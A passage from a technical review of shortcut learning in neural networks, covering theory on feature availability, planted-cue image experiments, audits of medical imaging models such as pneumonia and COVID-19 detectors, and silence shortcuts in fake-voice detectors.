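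Two differences between the experiments and the maximum-margin theory may explain why linear networks showed only a small bias, even though a linear classifier favours large features in the theory. First, Hermann and colleagues trained with squared error. If a feature becomes 64 times larger, a linear network can make its weight 64 times smaller, so the best fit under squared error makes the same predictions as before. Second, their inputs contained only the two features, with no noise that a network could use to memorise exceptions.

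### What the kernel proof shows

Hermann and colleagues also proved a result about two-layer networks in the kernel regime, where a fixed function, the kernel, describes a network's training. To measure how much such a network relies on feature *i*, they compared the function it learns with a version that rescales the feature by a factor *bᵢ*. The overlap between the two functions is 1 if they have the same shape. The sensitivity *ζᵢ* is a derivative of this overlap with respect to *bᵢ* at *bᵢ* = 1, and a larger value means that the network relies more on the feature.

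A linear network in this setting can learn only one pattern, so rescaling a feature multiplies the whole function by a constant. The overlap stays at 1, every derivative is zero, and neither feature has an advantage. A ReLU network can learn two patterns, and rescaling a feature changes their mixture. The sensitivities to the two features are equal for the first eight derivatives and differ at the ninth:

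|*ζ*₁| − |*ζ*₂| = *C* · (*a*₁²*μ*₁² − *a*₂²*μ*₂²),

where *C* is positive and *a* is availability. The network therefore relies more on whichever feature has the larger product of *a* and *μ*. Against a core feature with a predictivity of 0.9, a shortcut with a predictivity of 0.85 wins once it is 1.24 times as available. A shortcut with a predictivity of only 0.6 must be about five times as available.

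The proof does not fully support the researchers' conclusion that nonlinear architectures inevitably have a shortcut bias. A difference that appears only in the ninth derivative shows the direction of the bias but little about its size. The proof also replaces the ReLU kernel with a simpler approximation and assumes that the examples in each class lie very close to their average, in which case both features would predict the label almost perfectly. The approximation is therefore least reliable when the shortcut has exceptions, the case of most interest.

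Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, drop the assumption of small variance and find that linear networks can rely on shortcuts too. In their model, the data form clusters, and the large clusters contain the examples in which the shortcut agrees with the label. If the cluster centres are perpendicular and have length 1, a linear network trained with squared error gives each cluster's direction a weight of size *π*/(*V* + *π*), where *π* is the cluster's share of the data and *V* is the average variance within clusters. With *V* = 0.1, a cluster with 45% of the data gets a weight of 0.82 and one with 5% gets 0.33. With *V* = 0.001, both weights are close to 1.

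These results are compatible because Hermann and colleagues ask whether a network uses the shortcut more than the optimal classifier does, while Lim and colleagues ask whether it uses the shortcut at all. The linear network in Lim and colleagues' study is the best linear fit to unbalanced data. They also argue that maximum-margin theory cannot be the whole explanation, since the shortcut still dominates under squared error, which doesn't reward ever larger margins.

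### Bigger objects and clearer backgrounds

A feature's size in a list of numbers corresponds, in images, to the number of pixels it covers. Hermann and colleagues made images of 224 by 224 pixels that each contained a circle and a square in random places. The colour of the circle encoded the shortcut and the colour of the square encoded the core feature. They trained ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network with 18 layers, on these images. When the two colours were equally predictive, the network's shortcut bias grew as the circle became larger. When the circle covered four times as many pixels as the square, the network was biased towards the circle even when its colour was less predictive than the square's.

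Image classifiers may use backgrounds so often partly because backgrounds usually cover more pixels than the object. To test this idea on more realistic images, the researchers used Waterbirds, a dataset whose makers planted a shortcut by pasting photographs of birds onto separate photographs of land or water. The type of bird predicted the label 99% of the time, and the researchers varied how often the background did. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on birds in front of the "wrong" background fell much faster than it would have for an optimal classifier.

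They then changed the availability of the background in the training images. ResNet-18 became more accurate on birds in front of the wrong background when they enlarged the bird, or when they blurred the background, added noise to it, removed its colour or deleted parts of it. Since these changes can also remove information from the background, this test separates availability from predictivity less cleanly than the test with circles and squares.

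Lim and colleagues tried to measure availability directly, by calculating how closely a set of labels matches the patterns that a network's kernel learns fastest. They planted a square in the corner of handwritten digits and found that its availability rose as they enlarged it from 1 by 1 to 7 by 7 pixels. On Waterbirds and CelebA, the shortcut was more available than the true label. But they chose the shortcut labels for those two datasets based on the trained network's predictions, so this comparison is partly circular.

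### Cues that are only sometimes right

A planted cue can affect a network even if it isn't very reliable. In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) laid one of ten textures over each CIFAR-10 photograph and varied the probability that the texture matched the object's class. With ten classes, a match probability of 10% makes the texture uninformative. They trained a small convolutional network and ResNet-18 from scratch, then tested them on images whose object and texture indicated different classes. The last column shows the result after one more pass through training data in which the texture strongly predicted the label.

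| Texture matches class in training | Answers that follow the object | Answers that follow the texture | Follow the texture after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30.5% | 6.8% | 82.7% |
| 25% | 24.3% | 29.0% | 94.1% |
| 50% | 15.4% | 55.8% | 98.1% |
| 75% | 8.8% | 74.7% | 99.4% |
| 100% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

A texture that was wrong half the time still determined more than half of the answers. This is less surprising because the networks recognised the objects poorly. Even when the texture was useless, they got only 30.5% of the conflicting images right, so a texture that was right half the time may have been the best evidence they could use. The final column is more worrying because it suggests that training on clean data gives little protection if the shortcut appears in later data.

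Park and colleagues also degraded the training images while keeping the texture perfectly predictive, and the networks still relied on the texture. Poor image quality does not prevent networks from learning a shortcut that is still detectable in the degraded images.

### Low frequencies in texture tasks

Researchers can also do the reverse and remove a suspected shortcut from the training data. Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, did this for tasks that depend on fine patterns, including classifying fabrics, ground surfaces and microscope images of bowel tissue. They split each image into frequency components, where low frequencies carry gradual changes such as shading and high frequencies carry fine detail.

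The researchers first trained networks on complete images, then removed one frequency component at a time from the test images. Most of the loss in accuracy came from a few of the lowest frequencies. Removing the lowest component lowered accuracy by 28% on ground surfaces and 24% on bowel tissue. They then removed the lowest frequencies from both the training and the test images and trained new networks, which improved accuracy by up to 10%. On bowel tissue, for instance, the accuracy of ResNet-50, a larger version of ResNet-18, rose from 0.84 to 0.88.

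The complete images contain everything that the filtered ones do, so a network that made good use of all frequencies should have done at least as well on them. Şirin and colleagues infer that the networks rely on low frequencies although higher ones predict better. Filtering also raised accuracy on images with artificial fog by up to 40%, because fog mainly changes low frequencies. Results were mixed on blurred images, which lose fine detail. On ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, filtering improved accuracy by only 0.6%.

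The shortcuts discussed so far do well on an i.i.d. test, but relying on these low-frequency features lowers even i.i.d. accuracy. Şirin and colleagues define shortcuts more broadly to include them. The filtering may have helped partly by making the fine detail more "available", in the terms of Hermann and colleagues, and not only by removing a distraction. Each filtered dataset was rescaled to a standard range, and since low frequencies account for most of the variation in an image, this would have amplified the detail that remained.

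Networks do not always learn low frequencies first. In *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023) made four sets of artificial images with four classes each. In each set, one class contained frequencies from only one band, which varied across the sets from the lowest to the highest. ResNet-18 learned to recognise that class first in all four sets. The order of learning seems to depend on how clearly a frequency band distinguishes a class, and in many texture tasks the shading may happen to distinguish the classes most clearly.

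### Convolutional networks and transformers

The star-and-moon experiment showed that architecture can determine whether a network can use position at all. Suhail and Sethi compared three architectures on a planted positional cue in *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers* (2025), as did Suhail, Goel and Sethi in a short conference paper, *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers (Student Abstract)* (2026). They added a white square of 4 by 4 pixels to every training image in four standard datasets, in a position that depended on the image's class. They then measured the difference in accuracy between test images with the square and those without it.

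The difference was largest for vision transformers, smallest for convolutional networks, and in between for fully connected networks. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and combines information from all of them using a mechanism called attention. Attention alone does not account for the order of the patches, so designers usually add a positional encoding, which marks each patch's position in the image.

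The 2026 paper contradicts itself about the role of positional encodings. According to its abstract, the networks that almost entirely ignored the real image were transformers without positional encodings. According to its results and conclusion, transformers with the encodings relied most on the shortcut, while those without them came close to convolutional networks. The 2025 version did not test this. The version in the results is more plausible, because a transformer without positional encodings has little way to tell where the white square is.

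The ranking of architectures is less certain than it looks. The square identified the class in every training image, so a network could classify them all without learning the object. Removing the square also produces images unlike any in training, which could lower accuracy for reasons other than reliance on the square. Park and colleagues found the reverse ranking in an experiment on handwritten digits. When a texture had matched the digit perfectly in early training, a small attention network still classified 48.0% of images correctly when the texture and digit conflicted, compared with 3.2% for a small convolutional network. Neither design is safer in general, since each makes different features available.

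*Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) finds something similar with a more abstract feature. The label depends on whether a hidden half of a list of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. A longer list makes the feature less available, and random errors in the labels make it less predictive. Transformers handled label errors better, while fully connected networks handled long lists better when they had plenty of data. But the transformers had about 35 times as many parameters and were trained with different settings, so the difference may not be due to architecture alone.

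Suhail and colleagues also found that higher learning rates increased reliance on the white square, whereas earlier work on coloured digits found that they reduced reliance on colour. The results may differ because some digits had a colour that indicated the wrong label, while the white square never did.

### How planted cues differ from real artefacts

A white square that looks the same in every image and always indicates the correct class is about as easy a shortcut as a network could encounter. Real artefacts are often fainter and more variable, and may be mixed with the core feature. Wang and colleagues note that shortcuts that exist naturally in the data, such as a particular texture, are hard to find, unlike visible additions such as coloured patches. Suhail and Sethi leave such "unobvious" shortcuts to future work, and Park and colleagues limit their conclusions to artificial cues.

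Results may not carry over from one artificial test to another. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, compared standard tests of methods for reducing shortcut learning and found that the best methods on one test did poorly on another. They advise choosing a method by its performance on the test that most resembles the problem at hand, which is difficult when nobody knows what the shortcut is.

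Planting a cue also shows only whether the network relies on that cue. A network that ignores a planted square may still rely on another cue already in the photographs. The experimenter chooses how often the planted cue matches the label and how easy it is to see, whereas both are usually unknown for cues in a hospital's archive.

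## Shortcuts found in published medical models

Auditors of medical models rarely know in advance which cue to look for. Most start by suspecting that the network can tell which hospital or machine produced an image. If some hospitals see more sick patients than others, the network can use the image's source to predict the diagnosis without any sign of disease. In most of the cases below, the researchers retrained a published or standard design and examined their own copy.

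### A pneumonia detector that recognised the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, reproduced CheXNet, a network pretrained on ordinary photographs and then trained on chest X-rays to detect pneumonia. They used 158,323 X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images but only 1.2% of those from NIH and 1.0% of those from Indiana.

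A network trained on NIH and Mount Sinai images had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the two hospitals combined and 0.815 on images from Indiana. Its AUC was only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images and 0.733 on the NIH images, so it seemed to do better on the combined images than on either hospital's alone.

This is possible because the AUC measures how often a model ranks an image with pneumonia above one without it. When the two hospitals are pooled, the image with pneumonia comes from Mount Sinai and the one without it from NIH in about 73% of pairs. A rule that ignores the X-ray and ranks every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient gets all of these right. It does no better than chance on the roughly 25% of pairs that come from a single hospital, and it is wrong on the remaining 2%, which gives an AUC of about 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for this rule. If the network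 had ranked pairs from different hospitals by the same rule, and pairs from the same hospital as accurately as it actually did, its pooled AUC would have been about 0.93, almost exactly what it scored.

A second network, trained to identify which hospital an image came from, was right for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark the patient's left or right side, but the network didn't need it. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

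Training at a single hospital might not solve the problem. Another network distinguished portable X-rays taken on Mount Sinai's wards from those taken in its emergency department with 100% accuracy. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency department's images with black and white reversed. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%).

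These results show that the hospital is easy to recognise, but not that the pneumonia detector used it. To test whether it did, Zech and colleagues built five datasets, each with 10,000 NIH patients and 10,000 Mount Sinai patients. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% and varied how the cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at NIH | Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | AUC on new images from both | AUC in Indiana |
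|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The network did better on new images from the same hospitals when the hospital predicted the diagnosis more strongly. This is good evidence that it used the hospital as a shortcut, because the datasets were otherwise as similar as the researchers could make them. The decline in Indiana is less certain because the Indiana data contained only 39 images with pneumonia. The 95% confidence interval for the balanced network (0.645–0.819) also overlaps with the one for the worst network (0.552–0.730).

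The network trained on both NIH and Mount Sinai images dropped from 0.931 on images from those sources to 0.815 in Indiana, but networks trained on NIH or Mount Sinai images alone scored only 0.725 and 0.756 there. So although the 0.931 was inflated, pooling the data did not make the network worse at a new hospital.

### COVID-19 detectors trained on mismatched sources

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many researchers trained networks to detect the disease on chest X-rays. Images of infected patients were scarce, so they often took all the positive images from one collection and all the negative ones from another. A news article from the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) calls this "worst-case confounding", because a network can then get every label right by recognising which collection an image came from.

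DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a detector. Their positive images were 408 X-rays other researchers had gathered from scientific publications and websites, and their negatives came from the 112,120 NIH images that Zech and colleagues had used. The network did very well on new images from these sources but lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia in Spain. A network trained on the Spanish images also did well on new images from its own source and poorly on images from elsewhere. The Spanish images all came from one region, but the negatives came from a single hospital and the positives from several, and the two sets covered different periods.

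DeGrave and colleagues considered other reasons for the drop. Simpler models did no better, so the size of the network did not explain it. Another possibility was that the publications might have chosen images with obvious signs of disease, whereas the Spanish data were labelled from laboratory tests and included infected patients with normal lungs. The researchers therefore relabelled the Spanish images, counting one as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19, but the gap remained.

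They then used attribution maps to look for the shortcuts. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the letters that mark left and right, arrows drawn on the images, and the edges of the picture, none of which radiologists normally use to detect COVID-19.

Next, they trained a pair of generator networks, one to make negative X-rays look positive and the other to do the reverse. The training objective rewarded translations that looked like real images of the other class and required that translating an image there and back return the original. The generators made the lungs cloudier or clearer, as a doctor would expect, but they also added or removed text markers and changed the brightness of the borders. The detector usually assigned the translated images to the new class.

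The generators learned the differences between the two collections, which aren't necessarily the differences the detector used. DeGrave and colleagues therefore edited individual features by hand. In one test, they swapped the text markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. This divided the predicted odds of COVID-19 by about 280 for the positive image and multiplied them by about a million for the negative one. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None of these swaps lowered the odds for the positive image as much as the marker swap did, and only four raised the odds for the negative image more than it did.

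They also moved a patient's shoulders to the top corners of an image, where shoulders tended to appear in the positive collection, and the odds rose about 700-fold. These tests are more convincing than the maps alone because pasting in random patches usually changed the output less. But a few edited images can't show how often markers or shoulders decide the diagnosis.

According to the Allen School, several hospitals installed at least one of the faulty published models, COVID-Net, but it's unclear whether they used it for patients or only for research. DeGrave thought doctors rarely or never used these models clinically, since they usually diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test.

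Later work found shortcuts that cropping out the markers does not remove. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, studied contrast and sharpness, which depend on the scanner and on how its software processes the image. They took 46,894 X-rays with no findings, changed the contrast or sharpness of a random half, and trained networks to tell the halves apart. Since no image showed disease, these "detectives" could learn only the change in contrast or sharpness.

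The researchers then used the detectives to classify patients in COVID-19 datasets as positive or negative. On COVIDx, a public dataset from the makers of COVID-Net, the sharpness detective had an AUC of 0.84 and the contrast detective 0.81. On three datasets that medical professionals had curated, the AUCs were between 0.45 and 0.56, close to guessing.

Zhang and colleagues also trained one COVID-19 detector on COVIDx and another on images from Henry Ford Health, a US hospital group, where the positive and negative patients came from the same hospitals and the same months. The COVIDx detector had an AUC of 1.00 on new images from its own dataset but only 0.57–0.61 on the three curated datasets. The Henry Ford detector had a lower AUC on its own dataset (0.78) but a much higher one on other datasets (0.75–0.79). The COVIDx detector's perfect score should itself have raised suspicion, because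 the diagnosis is difficult.

The detectives are useful because they can check a dataset before anyone trains a diagnostic model on it, but they detect only the property they were built for. COVIDx may also contain other shortcuts, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the drop was due to contrast and sharpness.

### Why a drop at a new hospital is ambiguous

Testing a model at a new hospital is the most common check for shortcuts, but a lower score can have other causes, such as differences between the patients. Most of the Mount Sinai X-rays came from patients too ill to travel to the radiology department, while all of the Indiana patients were outpatients. A network that had learned real signs of severe pneumonia might miss milder cases.

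The labels may also mean different things from one source to another. Zech and colleagues' software counted a Mount Sinai image as positive if the radiologist's report mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than the other two sources used. Part of any drop in performance between sources may therefore come from the change in labelling standard. DeGrave and colleagues addressed this for their COVID-19 detectors by relabelling, though that doesn't rule out every difference between the patients.

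A detector can perform as well at a new hospital as it did at the original ones and still rely on shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam had entered from the front or the back, at hospitals they had not trained on. If either is associated with COVID-19 at both the original and new hospitals, a detector can use it as a shortcut and still pass the external test. The researchers concluded that only a minority of their detectors' performance came from real signs of the disease. This is plausible, but they measured only the half of the performance that was lost at the new hospitals, and not how much of the remaining half came from shortcuts.

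Some shortcuts exist almost everywhere because doctors treat patients in similar ways. A pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, and doctors often drain it with a tube. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning in Cardiothoracic Imaging*, a review of the field, describes an audit in which Rueckel and colleagues found that two publicly available pneumothorax detectors responded to the chest tube and performed very differently in patients with and without one. Such a detector could pass tests at many hospitals and still miss the patients who most need a diagnosis, since they don't yet have a tube.

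Comparing patients within one hospital can help here, because it keeps the scanners and labelling rules largely the same. Researchers can compare patients with and without a tube, or choose test patients so that the suspected shortcut is equally common among the sick and the healthy. *Who Is the Surgeon Now*, a review of artificial intelligence in orthopaedics, describes a network that appeared to detect hip fractures, but its performance collapsed when researchers balanced the patients and details of their care in this way. The method works only for factors that someone has recorded.

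### Predicting diet from a knee X-ray

It is usually hard to tell how much of a diagnostic score comes from disease and how much from shortcuts. Hill and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by choosing labels that should have nothing to do with the image. They trained networks on thousands of knee X-rays to predict whether patients avoided refried beans or beer, and the networks did better than chance.

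An NYU announcement calls the models' accuracy high, while *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism*, an article on the language people use about artificial intelligence, calls it moderate. Even moderate accuracy would suggest a shortcut, because nobody believes that a knee joint shows whether a person eats beans.

Dartmouth Health, where several of the researchers work, names differences in X-ray equipment and markers of the clinical site as possible shortcuts. If people in one city eat more refried beans than people in another, a network that recognises the city's scanner can partly predict their diet. The networks could even learn the year of an X-ray. The researchers tried to remove such influences with little success, because the networks learned other patterns instead.

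The result shows that a label can be predictable from a medical image without any medical connection between them. Not every clue need have been a technical artefact, because a knee X-ray also contains information about a person's sex, age and weight, all of which may be associated with what they eat and drink. Predicting a disease from knee X-rays somewhat better than chance is therefore weak evidence that the disease affects the knee. A label with no plausible link to the knee could serve as a control. If a network predicts that label about as well as the disease, its score for the disease is little evidence of a medical connection.

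### Scanners of the same model

Buying identical machines may not spare hospitals these problems. In *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026) examined four scanners of the same model and found that each left its own "fingerprint" in the images. The scanners used photoacoustic imaging, a newer technique that sends laser pulses into the body and records the ultrasound that tissue emits as it absorbs the light. One scanner, for example, produced ring-shaped noise and streaks from broken sensors, while some of another's sensors responded slightly too early.

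The researchers then used calf images from two of the scanners, covering 153 people with peripheral artery disease, which narrows the arteries of the legs, and 142 healthy people. They corrected the images by replacing signals from broken sensors, reducing noise and aligning the skin surface. The visible differences between the scanners mostly disappeared, but a network could still identify the scanner with an AUC of 1.0. Even with only a patch of tissue 3 millimetres wide as input, the network reached an AUC of 0.98 using six wavelengths of light and 0.74 using one.

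To find out whether a disease detector would use the fingerprints, Bender and colleagues varied how strongly the scanner was associated with disease in the training data. Let *a* and *b* be the numbers of sick and healthy people on the first scanner, and *c* and *d* the numbers on the second. The strength of the association is

*φ* = (*ad* − *bc*) / √((*a* + *b*)(*c* + *d*)(*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*)).

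The correlation *φ* between scanner and disease is 0 when the two are unrelated and 1 or −1 when the scanner determines the label. Every training set had 96 people, 48 from each scanner, and half of the 96 were sick. For example, at *φ* = −0.5, the first scanner had 12 sick and 36 healthy people, and the second had 36 sick and 12 healthy.

The researchers tested every detector on the same 64 people, 16 from each combination of scanner and health. Because they measured accuracy separately in these four groups, they could calculate how a detector would do under any association. If *T*₁ and *T*₂ are the proportions of sick people it identifies on the two scanners, the proportion overall is

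*T*(*φ*) = ((1 + *φ*)/2) · *T*₁ + ((1 − *φ*)/2) · *T*₂.

A detector trained at *φ* = −0.5 did well when the test data had the same or a stronger association, but its AUC fell steadily as the association weakened and reversed. A detector trained at *φ* = 0 did about equally well on all test sets. The bias was already evident at *φ* = 0.25 and −0.25, meaning that 30 of the 48 sick people came from one scanner and 18 from the other. A small study could easily end up with such an imbalance by chance. At *φ* = 1 or −1, the detectors' predictions depended only on the scanner.

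The scanner was also much easier to recognise than the disease, for which the AUC was only about 0.77. Bender and colleagues think this made the model more likely to use the shortcut, much as models in planted-cue experiments can use a more available feature instead of a more predictive one. The bias might therefore be smaller if the disease were easier to detect or the scanner harder to recognise.

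The detector trained at *φ* = 0 also shows that a network can contain information about a scanner without relying on it. Its early and middle layers still carried clear information about the scanner, but its accuracy did not differ notably between the two scanners. To show a shortcut, one therefore has to show that the network's output changes with the hospital or scanner, not just that its internal activations reveal which one produced the image. Zech and colleagues' hospital-recognition test is even weaker evidence about their pneumonia detector, because they trained a separate network to recognize the hospital, which shows only that the images contain that information.

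The study had only 16 people in each test group, so one person's result changes that group's accuracy by about 6 percentage points. The two scanners were also different versions of the same model, so some of the fingerprint may come from the version rather than the individual machine.

### Adding part of a hospital's data

In *Deceptive bias measurement in deep learning*, Kheiri, Rahnamayan and Makrehchi (2026) used a different method to test whether networks rely on which hospital an image came from. They trained networks to distinguish two types of lung cancer in microscope images of tumours from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public collection from many medical centres. Centres prepare, stain and scan tissue differently, and earlier studies had found that networks can recognise where a TCGA image came from.

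The researchers first trained a network without any images from one centre and measured its errors on that centre's images. They then trained it again with the centre's images of one cancer type but not the other. The extra images should do little harm if the network relied only on signs of cancer, but if it learned to recognise the centre, it might assign all of the centre's images to the one type it had seen from there.

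Something close to the second outcome happened with images from Johns Hopkins University, in an experiment that used four centres and a standard network called EfficientNet. When trained without Johns Hopkins images, the network misclassified 14% of that centre's test images of one cancer type and 50% of the other. After the researchers added only Johns Hopkins images of the second type, errors on the first type rose to 71% and errors on the second fell to 7%. The average error across the two types rose only from 32% to 39%, so overall accuracy would have hidden most of the change.

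Kheiri and colleagues summarise such results in a score that they call the Deceptive Signal:

*S* = (change in error on the type left out) − (change in error on the type added).

For Johns Hopkins, the score is 0.57 − (−0.43), or 1.00. The score can range from −2 to 2, and a value near 0 means that the added images affected both types about equally. It was positive for all three networks tested and every choice of centres, mostly between 0.13 and 1.01. One network has a reported score of 1.15, but the error rates printed beside it give only 0.37.

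A model can score high without using a shortcut, because any improvement on the added type raises the score through its second term, even when the model has learned how that cancer really looks in the centre's patients. The rise in errors on the type left out is therefore better evidence of a shortcut, and it was sometimes small. With three centres, EfficientNet's error on one type from the tissue supplier Asterand rose only from 63% to 70%.

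Adding images of one type also makes that type more common in the whole training set, which could make the network predict it more often at every centre. Kheiri and colleagues could have distinguished this effect from recognition of the target centre by also testing the network on images from the other centres, but they tested it only on images from the target.

More fundamentally, adding only one cancer type creates an association between the centre and the label that may not have been there before. The experiment shows how readily a network learns such a shortcut, but not how much a network trained on all of the TCGA data relies on one. Zech and colleagues' experiment with different pneumonia rates has the same limitation. To find out what an existing model uses, one has to change its inputs without retraining it.

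## Tests that remove or alter part of the input

In an input perturbation test, researchers alter a feature they suspect a trained model relies on, using the same rule for every test input, and compare the effect with that of a sham control. Several well-known studies skip this comparison, which makes their results harder to interpret.

### Why an edit needs a control

A sham control separates the effect of the feature from the effect of an unfamiliar input. Suppose a network classifies 90% of photographs correctly, but only 60% after researchers paint a grey box over a suspected feature. If it scores 65% when they paint the same box over an unrelated part of each photograph, the feature accounts for only 5 of the 30 points lost. In general,

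effect of the feature = accuracy after the sham edit − accuracy after removing the feature.

*Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) found that blacking out pixels pushed image classifiers towards unrelated classes and made them worse at using the rest of the picture. It also made the attribution maps from LIME, a popular method that works by hiding parts of an image, indistinguishable from random ones. In a medical example from *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026), masking areas outside a tumour moved the prediction towards "healthy" although the tumour was still visible. Without a control, an auditor might conclude that the model had relied on the masked tissue.

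With a vision transformer, researchers can greatly reduce the bias by leaving out patches of the image instead of painting them black.

Subtracting the effect of a control is not always enough, because if random edits also change the output a lot, the model may just be fragile. *Prune to Probe* (2026) switches off units inside a language model instead of editing its input. To guard against fragility, it rejects any case in which matched random edits have a large effect, even if the intended edit has a much larger one.

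Researchers can also train a new model on the edited inputs. If the new model does well, the edit left usable information in place, so a total loss of information does not explain the original model's failure. Bindra and Panwar combined this check with a sham control in their tests on brain and heart recordings.

### Silence in fake-voice detection

The ASVspoof challenges are public competitions in distinguishing genuine recordings of speech from fake ones. In the 2019 dataset, genuine recordings tend to begin and end with longer silences than fake ones, because text-to-speech systems usually produce speech with no pause around it. In *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden*, Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues (2021) trained a small network on only the length of each recording's opening silence. It had an equal error rate (EER) of 15.1% on the test set, compared with 50% for guessing. The EER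 is the error rate at the threshold where the proportion of fakes accepted equals the proportion of genuine recordings rejected.

The length of the silence therefore predicts the label, but ordinary detectors may not use it. The researchers next trained three standard detectors in three ways: on whole recordings, on random 2.4-second slices that only sometimes include the opening silence, and on recordings with the silence trimmed. The table gives their EERs on test recordings prepared in the same way.

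| Detector | Silence kept | Random slices | Silence trimmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual network | 5.9% | 24.7% | 27.2% |
| Convolutional network | 7.5% | 20.0% | 26.3% |
| Recurrent network (LSTM) | 8.3% | 19.1% | 27.3% |

The detectors trained without silence had still learned something about fake voices. The convolutional network had an EER of only 0.7% on trimmed recordings from the development set, whose fakes came from the same six systems as the training data. The core features it had learned from those systems did not carry over to the thirteen other systems in the test set, whereas the shortcut, short silences, did.

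These experiments retrain the detector each time. To test an existing one, Müller and colleagues trained an LSTM on whole recordings and trimmed only the test set, which raised its EER from 7.4% to 35.3%. The LSTM trained on trimmed recordings had a lower EER, 27.3%, so the loss of information does not explain all the errors. The network may have treated missing silence as a sign of a fake, or it may have made errors because the recordings started abruptly. Removing the same amount of speech as a control would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

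The problem also affects end-to-end models. RawNet2, which takes the raw waveform as input, had an EER of 3.6% when trained with silence and 15.5% when trained without it. On the two parts of the 2021 challenge, its EER rose from 6.3% to 20.8% and from 10.4% to 27.4%.

A detector can reasonably use the sound of a silence, because a real pause contains faint background noise and traces of the microphone that a speech synthesiser may fail to imitate. The length of the silence is an artefact, so relying on it is a shortcut. Trimming the silence removes both the shortcut and the legitimate evidence.

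### Adding silence instead of removing it

Rubio, Bello and colleagues (2026), in *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures*, avoided this problem by adding silence. They began with a causal graph, a diagram of which quantities affect which others. In the graph, the source of the speech, either a human voice or a synthesis system, leaves two kinds of trace. Intrinsic traces, *Z*, such as distortions in the sound wave, come from synthesis itself. Incidental traces, *C*_d, such as the amount of silence, come from choices that a system's makers could easily have made differently. Outside factors, *C*_i, such as a telephone line, affect genuine and fake speech alike.

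Ordinary domain shift occurs when *C*_i differs between training and use. A shortcut requires that *C*_d be associated with the label in the training data and that the network's internal representation depend on *C*_d even when *Z* is held fixed. Editing a finished recording can hide *Z* but cannot change it. So if adding silence outside the speech raises the error rate, the likely reason is that the network uses *C*_d.

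The researchers tested detectors built on XLS-R, a network pretrained on speech. They trained some with artificial noise only and others with a wider range of changes that included trimming silences at random. They then put four seconds of digital silence at the start of every fake test recording. Their measure is the relative change in the detection cost, a weighted sum of the two kinds of error:

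*δ* = (cost after the edit − cost before) / cost before.

The last column of the table converts this back into a cost.

| Test data | Training | Cost before | *δ* | Cost after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 2019 | Noise only | 0.004 | +63.7 | 0.26 |
| ASVspoof 2019 | With trimming | 0.203 | +0.49 | 0.30 |
| ASVspoof 2021 | Noise only | 0.302 | +0.57 | 0.47 |
| ASVspoof 2021 | With trimming | 0.442 | +0.29 | 0.57 |

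Added silence raised the noise-only detector's cost by about 0.26 on the 2019 data and 0.17 on the 2021 data. It raised the cost of the detector trained with trimming by 0.10 and 0.13. Measured by *δ*, the noise-only detector was 130 times as sensitive to silence as the other detector on the 2019 data, and its sensitivity almost vanished on the 2021 data. Most of this contrast arises because *δ* divides by the starting cost, which was only 0.004 for the noise-only detector on the 2019 data. Training with trimming reduced the reliance on silence, but these figures don't support Rubio and colleagues' conclusion that it removed the reliance completely.

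The study had no sham control, but some of its other edits serve a similar purpose. Adding loud white noise to the fake recordings changes them drastically but gave the noise-only detector a *δ* of only +5.2 on the 2019 data. Changing the peak volume gave at most +0.22. The best evidence comes from the 2021 data, where the organisers had cut the opening silence from the genuine recordings. Adding silence to all recordings, genuine and fake, lowered the noise-only detector's cost from 0.30 to about 0.24. An edit that merely confused the detector probably wouldn't make it more accurate.

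Edits to the spectrum are harder to interpret. Removing all sound below 2 kHz from every recording gave a *δ* of +33 for the noise-only detector on the 2019 data and +8 for the one trained with trimming. On the 2021 data, the figures were +2.8 and +3.2. Because the edit harmed every detector, Rubio and colleagues infer that it hid intrinsic traces. That is plausible, but speech without its low frequencies is also very different from the training data, which could itself explain the harm.

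The researchers' example of domain shift was the telephone codecs in the 2021 data, which compress genuine and fake speech alike. Codecs raised the two detectors' costs by similar proportions (+0.81 and +0.68), as expected if neither detector used them to predict the label. But the effects could also be similar because the detectors share a shortcut, so this comparison works only if one of them is known not to use that shortcut.

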